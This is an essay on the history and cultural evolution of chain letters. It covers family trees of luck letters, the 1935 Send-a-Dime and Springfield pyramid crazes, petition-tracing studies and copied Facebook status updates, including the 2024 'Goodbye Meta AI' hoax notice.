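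Selection explains this in enzymes, because a molecule with a broken active site doesn't work. The explanation for chain letters may be simpler. A copier who misreads an ordinary word will probably notice that the sentence no longer makes sense, but nothing in the sentence shows that the name Craduit should be Dadditt. The 33 letters aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because a letter that had lost its request for copies would probably never have reached Bennett.

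The copier's understanding also matters in a pair of linked changes. When General Walsh losing his life became Gene Welch losing his wife, the money that had come "before his death" came "before her death" instead. Bennett and his coauthors liken this to two mutations that would each be harmful alone but are harmless together. The analogy is imperfect because the second mutation in a gene has to arise by chance, whereas a person who had typed "wife" could see that "his death" was now wrong and fix it.

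### Did "Kiss" come from "Love"?

On the tree, the Kiss title descends from the Love title. Bennett and his coauthors found support for this in the sum Welch received. It was $775,000 in the group before the Love letters, $7,755,000 in the Love letters and $7,755 in nearly all the Kiss letters. If Love came first, somebody typed an extra 5 and somebody later dropped three zeros. If Kiss came first, both errors had to happen before the Kiss letters, and then somebody had to put the zeros back.

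VanArsdale thinks this part of the tree is probably wrong. His archive has 181 letters of the type, including three from February to May 1983 that have no title but are otherwise nearly identical to both the Kiss and the Love letters. He concludes that people added the two titles separately to untitled letters. The sums of money are also consistent with this, because the untitled letters could have had $7,755,000, which the Love letters kept and the Kiss letters shortened. In any case, VanArsdale advises against using sums of money to trace descent, because the same changes often arise independently.

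A phrase in the texts he compares also counts against Kiss descending from Love, because somebody would have had to restore the older wording. The Kiss letters in his table promise luck "provided you in turn send it back out," as do the untitled letters and the older ones with religious titles. The Love letters have "providing you, in turn, send it on."

VanArsdale also objects that the measure gives too much weight to long insertions. The Kiss title has 61 characters and the Love title little more than half as many. In an invented example, an untitled letter compresses to 1,000 bytes, or to 1,025 with the Love title and 1,045 with the Kiss title. The untitled letter's relatedness is then 1,000 ÷ 1,025 = 0.98 to the Love letter and 1,000 ÷ 1,045 = 0.96 to the Kiss letter, although a copier makes only one decision in adding either title. VanArsdale suggests leaving titles out of the calculation.

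He is right about the scores, but they may not have caused the mistake. Neighbor joining allows branches to differ in length, so a long title may lengthen the branch leading to the Kiss letters without moving it. The missing untitled letters are probably the more serious problem, since without them the sample had no evidence of a common ancestor that had neither title.

### Letters with two parents

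Letter L28 was hard to place. It belongs to a branch of Love letters in which the payment to an RAF officer had risen from $70,000 to $470,000, but some of its details match much older letters. L21, from the same branch, is odd in a different way.

| Detail | Older letters with religious titles | L21 | L28 | Rest of the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's money | Usually $70,000 | $470,000 or $470 | $70,000 | $470,000 or $470 |
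| Woman with car trouble | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time before Welch's loss | Usually six days | Six days | Six days | 51 days |
| "Gen." or "General" Welch | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Bennett and his coauthors found it unbelievable that L28 had acquired both the $70,000 and "Gen. Welch" through new errors. An earlier change to 51 days would not help, because L21 would then have had to lose the whole car story and go back to six days. They concluded that whoever wrote L28, or possibly L21, had mixed two letters, which would be a case of horizontal transfer.

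VanArsdale's larger collection makes this less certain. His earliest letter with the car story, from July 1988, still has "six days," and letters with that combination survived well into the 1990s. L28 could descend from one of them. The remaining details, the money and the name, could both be typing errors, since $470,000 without the 4 is $70,000 and Gene without its last letter is Gen.

Someone could also have restored an old name from memory, without a second letter to copy from. Bennett, Li and Ma's *Chain Letters Home Page* (1999) includes a message from a reader, Sonia John, who had shown her copy to a friend. The friend got as far as "Gene Wall," objected that "it is supposed to be 'General Walsh!'" and called the letter a fake.

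The evidence for horizontal transfer is much better in the 1990s letters that have both the Kiss and Love titles, because two people are unlikely to have invented either title independently. Small details also show that different people combined the two titles. The officer who gets the money works for Pan Am in one group of 12 such letters, and Gene Wall loses his wife after ten days in another group of five.

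A family tree gives each letter a single parent, so it has no good way to show a letter that has more than one. Bennett and his coauthors describe a similar problem with languages. When Dario Benedetto and two colleagues in Rome applied a similar compression method to 52 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English came out as a Romance language close to French. English is Germanic by descent, but it took many words from French after the Norman Conquest. In *Phylomemetics*, which discusses the copying of both manuscripts and genes, Howe and Windram (2011) note that networks show some relationships better than trees do when horizontal transfer has occurred.

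*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a post on the blog The Genealogical World of Phylogenetic Networks, used NeighborNet to draw a network from the similarity scores for the 33 letters. NeighborNet shows conflicting groupings as a mesh instead of forcing a choice between them. The network was not very treelike. A few groups stood out reasonably well, but L2, L13, L23 and L31 had no clear place. Long lines led to the individual letters, which means that much of each letter's text was unique to it.

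The long lines are unsurprising, since Bennett had only a tiny fraction of the letters in circulation and each of his had its own typing errors. The mesh is harder to interpret because it could have come from people mixing two letters, people making the same mistake separately, or a measure that picks up irrelevant similarities. The network was built from the same scores as the tree, so it isn't an independent check on them.

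The blog post's main criticism is that the scores measure overall similarity, while only some similarities are evidence of close kinship. Two letters that both say "New England" probably share an ancestor in which somebody replaced "the Netherlands," but two that both say "the Netherlands" may be alike only in not having inherited that change. A compression program counts both kinds of match. The tree still groups small details sensibly, which suggests that the scores contained enough useful information to sort out many of the closest relatives. This is weaker evidence for the deeper branches, where the dispute over Kiss and Love lies.

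Nobody knows the true tree of the 33 letters, so the wrong branches can't be counted exactly. Manuscript researchers have created collections with a known tree by copying a text by hand in a planned order. In *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* (2009), Merivuori and Roos tried a measure closely related to the chain-letter one on the largest of these collections. *Compression-based Similarity* (2011) gives its formula: the size of both texts compressed together minus the compressed size of the smaller one, all divided by the compressed size of the larger. For the invented pair, which compress to 900 and 950 bytes separately and 1,100 bytes together, the distance is (1,100 − 900) ÷ 950 = 0.21. Identical texts would have a distance of about zero.

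The collection had 67 copies, of which the program received 37, some with large parts missing. Merivuori and Roos scored the tree by whether it correctly showed which of two copies was closer to a third. The tree scored 53%, compared with about 50% for guessing and 76% for the best known method. The program tended to group copies with the same passages missing, even when they were not closely related. After the researchers filled the gaps with words drawn at random from the other copies, the score rose to 61%.

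This poor result doesn't mean that the chain-letter tree is equally bad, because the manuscript test used different compressors and the same software had done well on simpler collections. But the problem with missing text probably applies to luck letters too, since letters that independently lost the story of the unbeliever's death could look more closely related than they were.

A better tree would still not explain why some letters spread more than others. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes trees of this kind as representing common ancestry and the splits that followed. In one branch of the Kiss letters, somebody rewrote the Philippine story so that Welch's wife "had won $50,000" in a lottery before she died, and added that the money reached Welch four days after he decided to mail the letter. This is one small change near the end of a branch on the tree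 of 33 letters, but VanArsdale's archive has 24 Kiss letters with the new story from 1984 to 1998 and only eight with the old one, none later than 1989.

The new version clearly took over among the Kiss letters, and VanArsdale found no other change that could explain it. He suggests that readers liked finding a lottery win so near the top of the page. The new story also made it clearer that Welch got the money only after deciding to mail the letter, which may have persuaded more people to send their copies. Both changes came in the same rewritten passage, so letters inherited them together, and researchers cannot use the family tree to separate their effects.

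## Send-a-Dime, the money chain letter of 1935

The Prosperity luck letters of the early 1930s promised money but gave no source for it. In the spring of 1935, someone in the American West rewrote one so that its readers would pay each other. Newspapers called the new version Send-a-Dime. It spread across the United States and abroad, and most of the craze was over within weeks of the first newspaper story.

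*The Origin of Money Chain Letters* (VanArsdale, 2014) reprints a copy mailed to a woman in Heimdal, North Dakota, that May. A list of six names and addresses appears under the heading "Prosperity Club." The reader has three days to make five copies of the letter, leaving off the top name and adding their own at the bottom, and mail them to five friends. The reader must also send ten cents "as a charity donation" to the person whose name they removed. The promised return, once the reader's own name reaches the top, is 15,625 letters containing $1,562.50. This promise is followed by the question, "Is this worth ten cents to you?"

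### Where the $1,562.50 comes from

Suppose Ann obeys the letter and mails five copies with her name in sixth place. If every recipient obeys, the next round produces 25 letters with her name in fifth place, and the three rounds after that produce 125, 625 and 3,125 letters as she moves up the list. After one more round, 15,625 letters have her name at the top. Each recipient mails her a dime, for a total of $1,562.50.

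For Ann to receive the full sum, all 19,530 people in those six generations must obey. If only some do, the compliance rate reduces her takings at each of the six steps:

expected number of dimes = (5 × compliance rate)⁶

The quantity in brackets is the letter's reproduction number, so Ann can expect that number multiplied by itself six times.

| Compliance rate | Reproduction number | Expected dimes | Expected sum |
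|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15,625 | $1,562.50 |
| 80% | 4 | 4,096 | $409.60 |
| 60% | 3 | 729 | $72.90 |
| 40% | 2 | 64 | $6.40 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | $0.10 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.016 | Less than a cent |

If 20% of recipients continue the chain, the number of letters in circulation stays steady, and the average sender gets the dime back but loses the price of six stamps.

Even if everyone obeyed the letter, not everyone would get rich, because it only moves dimes from one person to another. Each full payoff takes a dime from 15,625 people, so whenever the chain stopped, only about one participant in 15,625 would have collected. The chain would also have to stop soon. If one person started it, the sixth generation would have 15,625 members, and paying all of them in full would take 244 million more people, nearly twice the population of the United States at the time.

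The letter doesn't explain this arithmetic. VanArsdale thinks its author meant the figure of 15,625 as a challenge, and that readers learned how the list worked by checking it. One reader told a Denver newspaper that she understood only after sitting up all night putting 15,625 marks on paper.

Stating the payoff in both letters and dollars also protected it from copying errors. The earliest known text, which the Paper Chain Letter Archive reproduces from the *Denver Post* of April 19, 1935, has two mistakes. It asks for six copies, which would yield 46,656 dimes, and it gives the value of 15,625 dimes as $1,652.50 instead of $1,562.50. Anyone could correct the second mistake by multiplying. In VanArsdale's collection of more than 30 copies, all but one have the right number of letters, whereas the sums in luck letters changed constantly.

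### The author

Whoever wrote Send-a-Dime reworked a Prosperity letter much like one that the folklorist Harry Hyatt collected in Illinois in 1933. Hyatt's letter already had a list of six names, told readers to remove the first name and add their own at the end, and asked for five copies. But it gave only the senders' towns and did not ask for money. Send-a-Dime added full addresses and the dime, and extended the deadline from 24 hours to three days. It dropped the promise of prosperity "within 9 days", the stories of winners and losers, and the order not to break the chain.

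VanArsdale suggests that a threat of bad luck next to a request for money would have looked like extortion. Threats are extremely rare in the surviving American money letters, although a Pittsburgh newspaper recalled in 1937 that the dime letters "often gave nasty warnings of disaster."

Nobody ever found the author. VanArsdale argues that she was a woman who acted alone, for charity, and made no money from the letter. The evidence for a charitable motive is fairly good, because most early copies had the words "Faith, Hope, Charity" near the top and the first reports of winnings concerned poor women. The evidence that the author was a woman is weaker, because it concerns only the people who circulated the letter. Women had long dominated charity chain letters, and the first 12 people who told the *Denver Post* they had received money were women.

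In July 1935 *Liberty* magazine published a Denver lawyer's supposed account of a client who wanted to help several families on relief by putting their names on dime letters. VanArsdale doubts the details. George Sylvester Viereck, a Nazi apologist, wrote the article under a pseudonym. The *Denver Post* had printed a similar story in April, in which a man helped the families.

### Denver's mail

The letter had been circulating for three or four weeks when the *Denver Post* first reported it. The bibliography of the Paper Chain Letter Archive summarizes the press coverage. On April 20 the *Post* reported that senders were believed to have approached nearly every home in the city. A week later the post office sorted 165,000 chain letters in one day, on top of 95,000 ordinary letters, and on April 29 the daily total reached 350,000 pieces. Newspapers disagreed about the normal daily volume of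 mail, so the *Post*'s claim that it had tripled may be too high, but the volume had at least doubled.

The post office called in more than 100 extra workers, according to Time's *Chain Fever*, and dimes popped out of the stamp-canceling machines. When the federal government declared the letters illegal, so many people complained that the postmaster had his home telephone disconnected. One restaurant owner returned from two days away to find 2,363 chain letters.

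Denver's mail volume began to fall around May 1, as the letter was starting to spread rapidly elsewhere. By May 8 it had raised the daily mail in St. Louis from 450,000 letters to about 800,000. On May 17 the Post Office Department announced that the fad was waning. In August the Denver post office still had 100,000 undeliverable chain letters, containing more than $3,000. VanArsdale's archive has 34 Send-a-Dime letters with postmarked envelopes, all from May 1935.

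### Why senders chose their recipients

Someone who believed in a luck letter only had to mail the copies, and what the recipients did with them made no difference to the sender's luck. But the sender of a dime letter lost money unless other people kept complying for six generations, and so had a good reason to care who received the copies.

The *Rocky Mountain News* reported on April 20 that most women who took part first telephoned the people on their list to make sure they wouldn't break the chain, and warned them to take the same precaution. Other senders asked passengers on Denver streetcars to circulate the letter and gave copies to those who agreed. VanArsdale thinks the three-day deadline helped by giving senders time to find willing recipients. Many copies had a postscript asking unwilling readers to return the letter, which would have let the sender try someone else.

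The formula shows why the warning to do likewise was important. Suppose that 40% of recipients normally comply and that Ann raises this to 80% among her own five by telephoning them. Her expected takings double, from $6.40 to $12.80. If everyone after her does the same, her expected takings are $409.60, which is 64 times the original $6.40.

Choosing recipients this way makes a letter grow faster. Nobody measured how many people complied in Denver, but if 40% did and each generation took four days, the number of new letters would double every four days, compared with every 27 days for the improved luck letter in VanArsdale's example. Stories of winnings, some of them true, brought in more people. The *Post* verified that one person had received $400.

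The money motive also made the collapse sharper. Senders approached the most willing people first, and these people soon had letters from several friends, so immunization set in quickly. Each refusal also lowered the expected payoff for everyone still deciding. If compliance falls from 40% to 20%, the expected payoff drops from $6.40 to ten cents, and a sensible person who sees this coming won't join. Luck letters are less vulnerable to this because a believer has a reason to copy them even when everyone else has stopped.

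The delay before any payment arrived made matters worse. If each generation took four days, the first dimes would arrive after more than three weeks. Anyone in Denver who joined in mid-April would still have been waiting when the fad there began to decline.

### Springfield, Missouri

Nothing in the dime letter stopped people from cheating by keeping the dime or mailing thousands of copies with their own name at the top. In early May, people in Springfield, Missouri, solved this problem by selling the letters face to face.

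A buyer paid the seller $5 for a letter and, while the seller watched, put another $5 in an envelope addressed to the person at the top of the list. A notary often certified the payment. The buyer then made two copies with the updated list and tried to sell each for $5. Two sales recovered the $10, and anything received later through the list was profit. VanArsdale says the list had 12 names, but the Paper Chain Letter Archive's *Pyramid Craze in Springfield, MO* gives ten. Ten names and two copies per buyer would yield 2¹⁰ × $5 = $5,120. In a lawsuit, buyers of $5 letters in Oklahoma City said the sellers had promised them almost exactly that amount.

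This was a much easier sale than the dime letter, because a buyer needed only two more buyers to break even. The local newspaper followed what happened:

- **May 2.** Stories of fortunes are going around. A reporter checks one about a woman who received $18 and finds that she got $1.50.
- **May 7.** "Springfield has gone wild over chain letters." A barber who has made $72 can't stay in his shop, because people holding letters with his name at the top keep telephoning to ask him to find them buyers.
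- **May 8.** Crowds fill chain-letter exchanges all over the business district, where rows of typists prepare the copies.
- **May 9.** "Every one had a letter to sell, and no one wanted to buy."
- **May 10.** Most of the exchanges have closed.

The notary could prove that a buyer had paid but could not find the next buyer. Each buyer then had two letters to sell and competed with the other sellers. Starting from one letter, 17 doublings produce 131,072 letters, more than the 100,000 people that *The Nation* said lived in Springfield. Because buyers and sellers were on the same few streets, a round could take hours instead of days. Only the notaries, who charged between ten and 50 cents a letter, were sure to make money.

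Promoters took the scheme to other cities. In Reno, Nevada, a chain-letter business called the Opportunity Club attracted more than 5,000 people, about a quarter of the city's population, in five days, according to *The Chain Letter of the Law*, a local-history article. In Hollywood, about 60 angry investors ransacked a "dollar chain" office and found $4.35 in stamp money. Many later pyramid schemes, including the Circle of Gold of 1978, copied the Springfield rules. The Circle of Gold cost $100 to join.

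### The law on money chains

On April 20, the day after the first story, the postal inspector Roy Nelson told the *Denver Post* that the dime letter broke two federal laws, one against lotteries in the mail and the other against mail fraud. A lottery requires a payment, a prize and chance. The dime letter clearly had the first two. A prize is also a matter of chance if it depends on what other people choose to do, according to a legal handbook of 1900 that discussed an earlier kind of chain letter.

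The fraud charge rested on one phrase, the promise that the reader "will receive" 15,625 letters. Some early copies had "may" instead of "will." A blank form from Denver in the Paper Chain Letter Archive has "should receive" and adds "providing the chain is unbroken." The form is undated, so its author may have been responding to Nelson or may have been more honest.

The Post Office's solicitor, Karl Crowley, ruled a week later that cash chain letters were illegal, punishable by up to $1,000 or five years in prison, but added that the law did not concern itself with trifles such as dimes. A newspaper remarked that enforcing the ruling would require arresting most of Denver. In May a federal grand jury there refused to indict three men who had mailed 1,200 one-dollar letters. Officials closed several shops that sold notarized or "certified" letters, but Denver's dime letters were already declining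 by then. The shortage of new recipients explains that decline better than fear of prosecution does.

The lottery law is now Section 1302 of Title 18 of the US Code, which bans mailing letters about lotteries and similar schemes whose prizes depend on chance. Section 1341 covers mail fraud. In the 1970s postal inspectors told people who complained about luck letters that the letters broke neither law, because they asked for nothing of value.

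Sellers of money chains adapted by keeping the letters out of the mail. One pyramid list from 1966, also in the Paper Chain Letter Archive, has the heading "DO NOT MAIL THIS LIST" and instructions for buyers to mail only the payment. But VanArsdale notes that such schemes are illegal in the United States whether or not they use the mail.

### "Make Money Fast"

The money letter that became famous on the early internet as "Make Money Fast" was already circulating on paper in 1988. It carried the name Dave Rhodes, promised $50,000, and told readers to send $1 to each of five people and mail at least 100 copies. It also recommended buying a mailing list for $13. Postal inspectors never traced Rhodes, and one suspected that a mailing-list company had invented him to attract customers.

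If each sender mails 100 copies, only one recipient in 100 has to comply to keep the letter going, compared with one in five for Send-a-Dime. Senders could therefore write to strangers instead of telephoning friends. The returns were poor. After a month, one person who mailed 400 copies of a similar letter in 1987 had received $40, less than the postage.

The electronic version told readers to post it on bulletin boards, which cost almost nothing and reached many people at once. *Chain letters*, a page on a Rutgers University website, describes a version with ten names in which money starts to arrive when the sender's name reaches fifth place. If each participant posts ten copies, the message will have appeared on more than 11 million bulletin boards by then, far more than existed.

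## Email petitions and Facebook status updates whose copying was recorded

People who signed the email petitions of the 1990s and early 2000s added their names at the bottom and forwarded the petition to friends. They kept every earlier name, whereas people who copied a Send-a-Dime letter removed the top one. A petition with 300 names therefore showed, in order, the 300 people it had passed through. Luck letters left no such record, so Bennett and his coauthors had to work out which letters descended from which by compressing the texts to compare their wording.

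*Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2008) traced two of these petitions from person to person. One, from 2002 and 2003, opposed the coming war in Iraq. The other, which began circulating in 1995, called for continued government funding of public broadcasting in the United States. Both grew out of hoaxes or naive misunderstandings, though almost everyone who signed seems to have believed in them. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg searched mailing-list archives on the web and found 637 copies of the Iraq petition with different lists of names, and 316 copies of the broadcasting petition with 13,052 names in all.

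### From 637 lists to one tree

The researchers couldn't simply lay the lists on top of one another because people had edited them. Some had replaced names with those of politicians. Some lists were missing a few names from the middle, others had blocks of up to 20 names that appeared twice, and one mixed the endings of two other lists.

To account for spelling differences, the researchers first treated two entries as the same person if both came directly after the same name and differed by only a few characters, such as "John Smith Santa Monica Calif" and "John Smith Santa Monica USA" (a pseudonym). This left 19,302 names. A program then linked each name to every name that came directly after it on any list, which produced 19,784 links.

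In a tree, everyone except the originator has exactly one predecessor, so 19,302 people need 19,301 links, and 483 links had to be removed. The program weighted each link by the number of copies that contained it, then found the tree with the greatest total weight. A sequence on 40 copies would therefore be chosen over a conflicting one on a single damaged copy. The researchers then dropped any names that no longer led to someone who had posted a copy.

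The finished tree has 18,119 signers, of whom 17,079 (94.26%) have exactly one person recorded as signing directly below them. The median signer is 288 steps from the originator. The uncorrected lists had much the same shape, so the correction method didn't create it.

### Why the depth was a surprise

Most people are connected by short chains of acquaintances, and the signers whose address lists survive had usually sent the petition to many people. If just two recipients of each signer's emails had signed in turn, the petition would have reached 18,119 signers by the 14th step.

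Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg simulated this sort of spread on a network of 4.4 million members of LiveJournal, a blogging site. In each round, 65% of new recipients ignored the petition and the rest forwarded it to all their friends. One recipient in ten posted a copy publicly, and the researchers looked only at the part of the tree that these copies revealed.

| | Iraq petition | Simple simulation |
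|---|---|---|
| Median number of steps from the originator | 288 | 5 |
| Largest number of signers at the same distance | 82 | 9,625 |
| Signers with exactly one recorded successor | 94% | 19% |

Limiting each sender to four or five friends still left thousands of signers at the same distance. The researchers then had people wait for different lengths of time before acting, and let them reply to everyone who had received the same email instead of forwarding it to their own friends.

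Suppose Maria sends the petition to Paul, Ruth and Tom, who know one another. If all three sign Maria's copy at once, they create three lists, each one name longer than hers. But if Paul signs first and replies to all, Ruth finds two copies in her inbox. In the model, she signs the one with more names, Paul's, and Tom later signs hers. This creates a single list three names longer than Maria's. When this happens in many groups of friends, it produces long, narrow chains.

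The new simulation matched the real tree on all three measures, but only when about 95% of those who acted on the petition replied to the group and about 22% posted their copies publicly. The researchers had too few complete email headers to check how many people actually replied to the group. In the real tree, they found posted copies from only 63 of the 17,562 signers who had a successor, or 0.4%.

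The economists Golub and Jackson (2010) proposed a simpler explanation. Their model has no friendship network and no delays. Each signer sends the petition to 30 new people, each of whom independently signs and forwards it with a probability slightly below one in 30. The reproduction number is therefore just under 1 (0.9996). Chains like this nearly always die out early. Golub and Jackson write that "most realizations are very small and have virtually no chance of being observed" (quoted in Good Authority's blog post *Selection bias in the study of chain emails*, 2010).

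Researchers find the few chains that survive by luck. With a reproduction number of 2, a petition would collect thousands of names in about a dozen generations. If the number is just under 1, each generation stays small and a petition can reach thousands of people only by lasting for hundreds of generations, so any large tree is likely to be deep.

Golub and Jackson tested the idea on a part of the broadcasting petition with 2,442 names, recovered from 70 posted copies. They generated random trees, revealed about 70 copies from each, and kept 10,000 cases in which the recovered part had between 2,442 and 3,250 names. The depths and widths of these recovered parts were close to the real ones. The number of successors per signer was also distributed similarly. On average, changing that number for about 0.6% of signers would have made the simulated and real distributions identical.

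This shows that delays and group replies aren't necessary to produce the shape, but they may still have been present, and the two explanations may be compatible. If the same friends keep sending each other the petition, many emails go to people who have already signed, which lowers the number of new signers. Golub and Jackson also call their choice of 30 recipients "essentially arbitrary." According to *Characterizing Branching Processes from Sampled Data* (Murai, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2013), researchers in the field had normally relied on informed guesses about how many successors people have. The paper proposes two ways to estimate this number from samples.

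The high share of signers with exactly one successor follows almost entirely from the number of ends in the Iraq tree. It has 557 ends, which are signers with no recorded successor. Every branching adds at least one end, so the tree can branch at no more than 556 signers. Subtracting both groups from the 18,119 signers leaves at least 17,006, or 93.9%, who must have exactly one successor. The actual share is 94.3%.

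Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell proved a general version of this in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*. Let δ be the share of signers who post their copies and k the largest number of successors any signer has. As δ shrinks, the recovered tree has fewer ends and so fewer branchings, but each posted copy still adds a path of earlier signers. With high probability, the share of signers in the recovered tree without exactly one successor is therefore at most a constant divided by log_k(1/δ), which approaches zero as δ does. This holds for a full tree of any shape, as long as k is fixed.

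Missing copies can hide branches, but they can't exaggerate the petition's depth, because they don't add names to a list. The petition really did pass through hundreds of people in a row, which is what the competing models need to explain.

### How many people signed

The same work offers a way to estimate the number of signers whose names never came to light. The first step is to estimate how often people posted their copies. The 557 signers at the ends of the tree are no use for this, because they are in the tree only because they posted. The other 17,562 are there because somebody after them posted, so their own behavior is a fair sample:

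share of signers who posted = (620 − 557) ÷ (18,119 − 557) = 0.36%

If 620 posted copies represent 0.36% of all signers, about 173,000 people signed. To estimate the number of emails, Kleinberg and colleagues collected 147 petition emails with intact headers, some from a third petition. Each email had gone to an average of 20.37 addresses, which implies about 3.5 million emails for the Iraq petition.

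On these figures, about one email in 20 produced a new signature, almost exactly the rate in VanArsdale's hypothetical luck letter, which has 20 copies and 5% compliance. But this rate is weak evidence of how persuasive the petition was, because the average signer in any finished tree has just under one successor, however quickly the tree grew or died out.

The estimate of 173,000 signers would have at least a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the true number if everyone were equally likely to post, independently of everyone else, but the data suggest that they were not. Among signers with a successor, 0.90% of those within ten steps of an end had posted, compared with 0.12% of those farther away. One likely reason is that a signer sent the petition to a publicly archived mailing list, and friends on the same list then replied to it. The higher rate would give about 69,000 signers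 and the lower one about 505,000, so the estimate could be off by more than a factor of two.

*How Did That Chain Letter Get To My Inbox?* (2008), a National Science Foundation article, points out that when a petition passes through hundreds of people, any of them can alter it. The petition studies tracked the names but not changes in the appeal above them. Facebook's records let researchers study changes in wording too.

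### Variation in Facebook status updates

In 2009, Facebook had no button for sharing another person's status update, so users had to copy the text and paste it into their own. That April, the company raised a 160-character limit that had left little room for both a message and a request to repost it.

In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues studied Facebook status updates posted up to October 2011. They collected updates containing English instructions such as "copy," "paste" and "repost," and grouped similar ones as variants of a single text. This yielded 4,087 texts, each with at least one variant that people had posted 100 times or more, and over 460 million copies in total.

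One Facebook status update from the American debate over health insurance began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. People copied its main form more than 470,000 times. Another 60,000 copies began with "thinks that," so that the update read as a sentence starting with the user's name. Some later variants replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours," and people who copied those variants reproduced the change.

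The researchers compared each copy with the versions that the user's friends had already posted and treated the closest one as its parent. They measured closeness by edit distance, the number of characters a copier would have to add or delete. Changing "thinks that" to "agrees that" means deleting five letters and adding five, a distance of ten. A post that matched none of the friends' versions exactly counted as a mutation. For the health care text, 11% of copies were mutations. At that rate, the chance of ten copies in a row without a change is 31% (0.89^10). The true mutation rate may be higher, since choosing the most similar parent tends to understate the changes.

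The popularity of variants was extremely uneven. Among the largest texts, it followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, which means that variants with ten times as many copies were about a hundred times as rare. One might take the few giants to be the best-worded versions. The researchers found that most of the pattern fits the Yule process, a model in which no wording has any advantage. It starts with one copy. Every existing copy is equally likely to be the next one that somebody reproduces, and a fixed share of new copies are mutations. When mutations are rare, the share of variants with exactly *y* copies approaches

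1 ÷ (*y* × (*y* + 1))

Half of all variants then have one copy, a sixth have two, and only one in a thousand has 1,000 or more. The variants with the most copies are mostly those that appeared early and had longer to multiply.

The exceptions were mostly games that told users to change the text. One asked people to add their place of birth. Nearly everyone had to edit it, but many people were born in the same big cities and independently produced identical variants. This resembles Sperber's attraction, in which separate changes converge on similar versions, although here the instructions caused the convergence.

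Mutations were more common near the beginning and end of a text. A four-word sequence in the middle of a text's most popular variant survived in 70% of the other variants, compared with 59% for the first four words and 50% for the last four. People may have missed the ends when selecting text with a mouse, or added their own remarks there after pasting. Slightly shorter variants spread a little more than longer ones, and variants with more spelling errors spread a little less. Texts with high mutation rates spread about as widely as texts with low rates, and there was no sign that texts were converging on a best version.

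Whole texts also merged, as the Death20 letter and its Latin American companion had on paper. Somebody combined a plea against bullying with an appeal for Amy Bruce, supposedly a seven-year-old with cancer. People made more than 10,000 exact copies of the result. In one version, the writer bets that 88% of readers won't repost it and that "the other 22" will, which adds up to 110%.

### Which phrases went with more copies

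Adamic and colleagues looked for four-word phrases that appeared in some variants of a text but not in others. For each phrase, they divided the average number of copies of the variants that had it by the average for variants of the same text that didn't. These are some of the highest ratios among phrases found in more than 20 texts:

| Phrase | Ratio | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| see how many people | 2.85 | 25 |
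| paste if you agree | 2.84 | 25 |
| please post this as | 2.59 | 23 |
| to copy and paste | 2.04 | 27 |
| if you love your | 2.00 | 21 |
| status for at least | 1.99 | 29 |
| post if you agree | 1.79 | 67 |

The four most widespread phrases, including "copy and paste this," each appeared in more than 200 texts and had ratios above 1.4. Every text in the sample had some instruction to copy, so the ratios compare one way of asking with another. They can't show that people are 40% more likely to copy a text that asks them to than one that doesn't.

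The age of a version can also distort these ratios. Suppose the original version of a text contains a phrase and has 1,000 copies. People make 19 variants, of which nine keep the phrase and ten lose it, and each variant gets 50 copies. The versions with the phrase then average (1,000 + 9 × 50) ÷ 10 = 145 copies and those without it average 50. The ratio is 2.9, even though the phrase made no difference to how well the variants did. This may have happened with "please post this as," which was in the earliest popular form of the health care text. Picking out the highest ratios from many phrases exaggerates them further.

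The ratios are still better evidence than the survival of a phrase in a luck letter. A phrase that does well in 67 texts on different subjects is unlikely to owe its success to the surrounding text in all of them. The evidence is somewhat better for challenges such as "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who" have some good quality "will". Variants with a "won't … will" phrase averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for variants overall. In 102 of the 144 texts where the phrase occurred, the person who introduced it had used it before in another text or had a friend who had. That suggests horizontal transfer, and a variant made by adding a phrase to an existing text doesn't have the advantage of being older. But the people who added the phrase may have differed from other users in ways that also helped, such as having more friends. Ruling this out would take an experiment that assigned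 the wordings at random.

With small edits, the health care text spread to people who probably wouldn't have posted the original. For users whose profiles listed political views, the researchers scored those views from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). People who posted the original averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version saying that no one should die "because Obamacare rations their healthcare" averaged 0.96. Those who posted a joke version about people who couldn't afford beer averaged 0.22.

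Users seldom posted the same text twice, which is consistent with immunization. Yet of the 61,979 people who posted a version unrelated to health care, 93% had a friend who had already posted one about it. The researchers suggest that seeing the original made people more receptive to parodies. This is plausible because a parody is funnier to someone who knows its target, but the 93% is hard to interpret without knowing what percentage of other users had such friends.

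*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) criticizes the study for relying on edit distance, which ignores meaning. The beer joke differs by only a few words from the political appeal it was adapted from, but it means something else. The paper also argues that copying and pasting no longer makes sense now that users can press "Share." Users have continued to do it, however.

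### Legal notices with no legal effect

In September 2024 a notice headed "Goodbye Meta AI" spread on Instagram, Facebook and Threads, all owned by Meta. It cited the advice of an unnamed attorney, warned that anyone who didn't post it would be taken to have agreed to Meta's use of their information and photos, and then stated that the user refused permission. TIME reported that more than 500,000 people shared one Instagram template of the notice. Euronews (2024) reported that the actors Julianne Moore and James McAvoy and the former football player Tom Brady were among those who posted it.

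Posting the notice did nothing, because users accept Meta's terms when they open an account and can't change them by posting a statement, as HuffPost UK explained. A Meta spokesperson told the BBC that sharing the notice "does not count as a valid form of objection," according to The Quint.

Notices like this have circulated since at least 2009. According to Fortune (2019), a message that year claimed that Facebook would charge users who didn't paste it by a deadline. One from 2012 invoked the "Berner Convention," apparently a garbled reference to the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty. Both came back in 2015, and a 2019 Instagram version cited "Channel 13 News." Poynter (2021) reported that a version addressed to "Facebook/Meta" was circulating by November 2021, and Snopes (2023) found the same refusal of permission in a warning about hijacked accounts. Fact-checkers treat these as variations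 on one hoax, judging by their resemblance rather than by a record of who copied whom.

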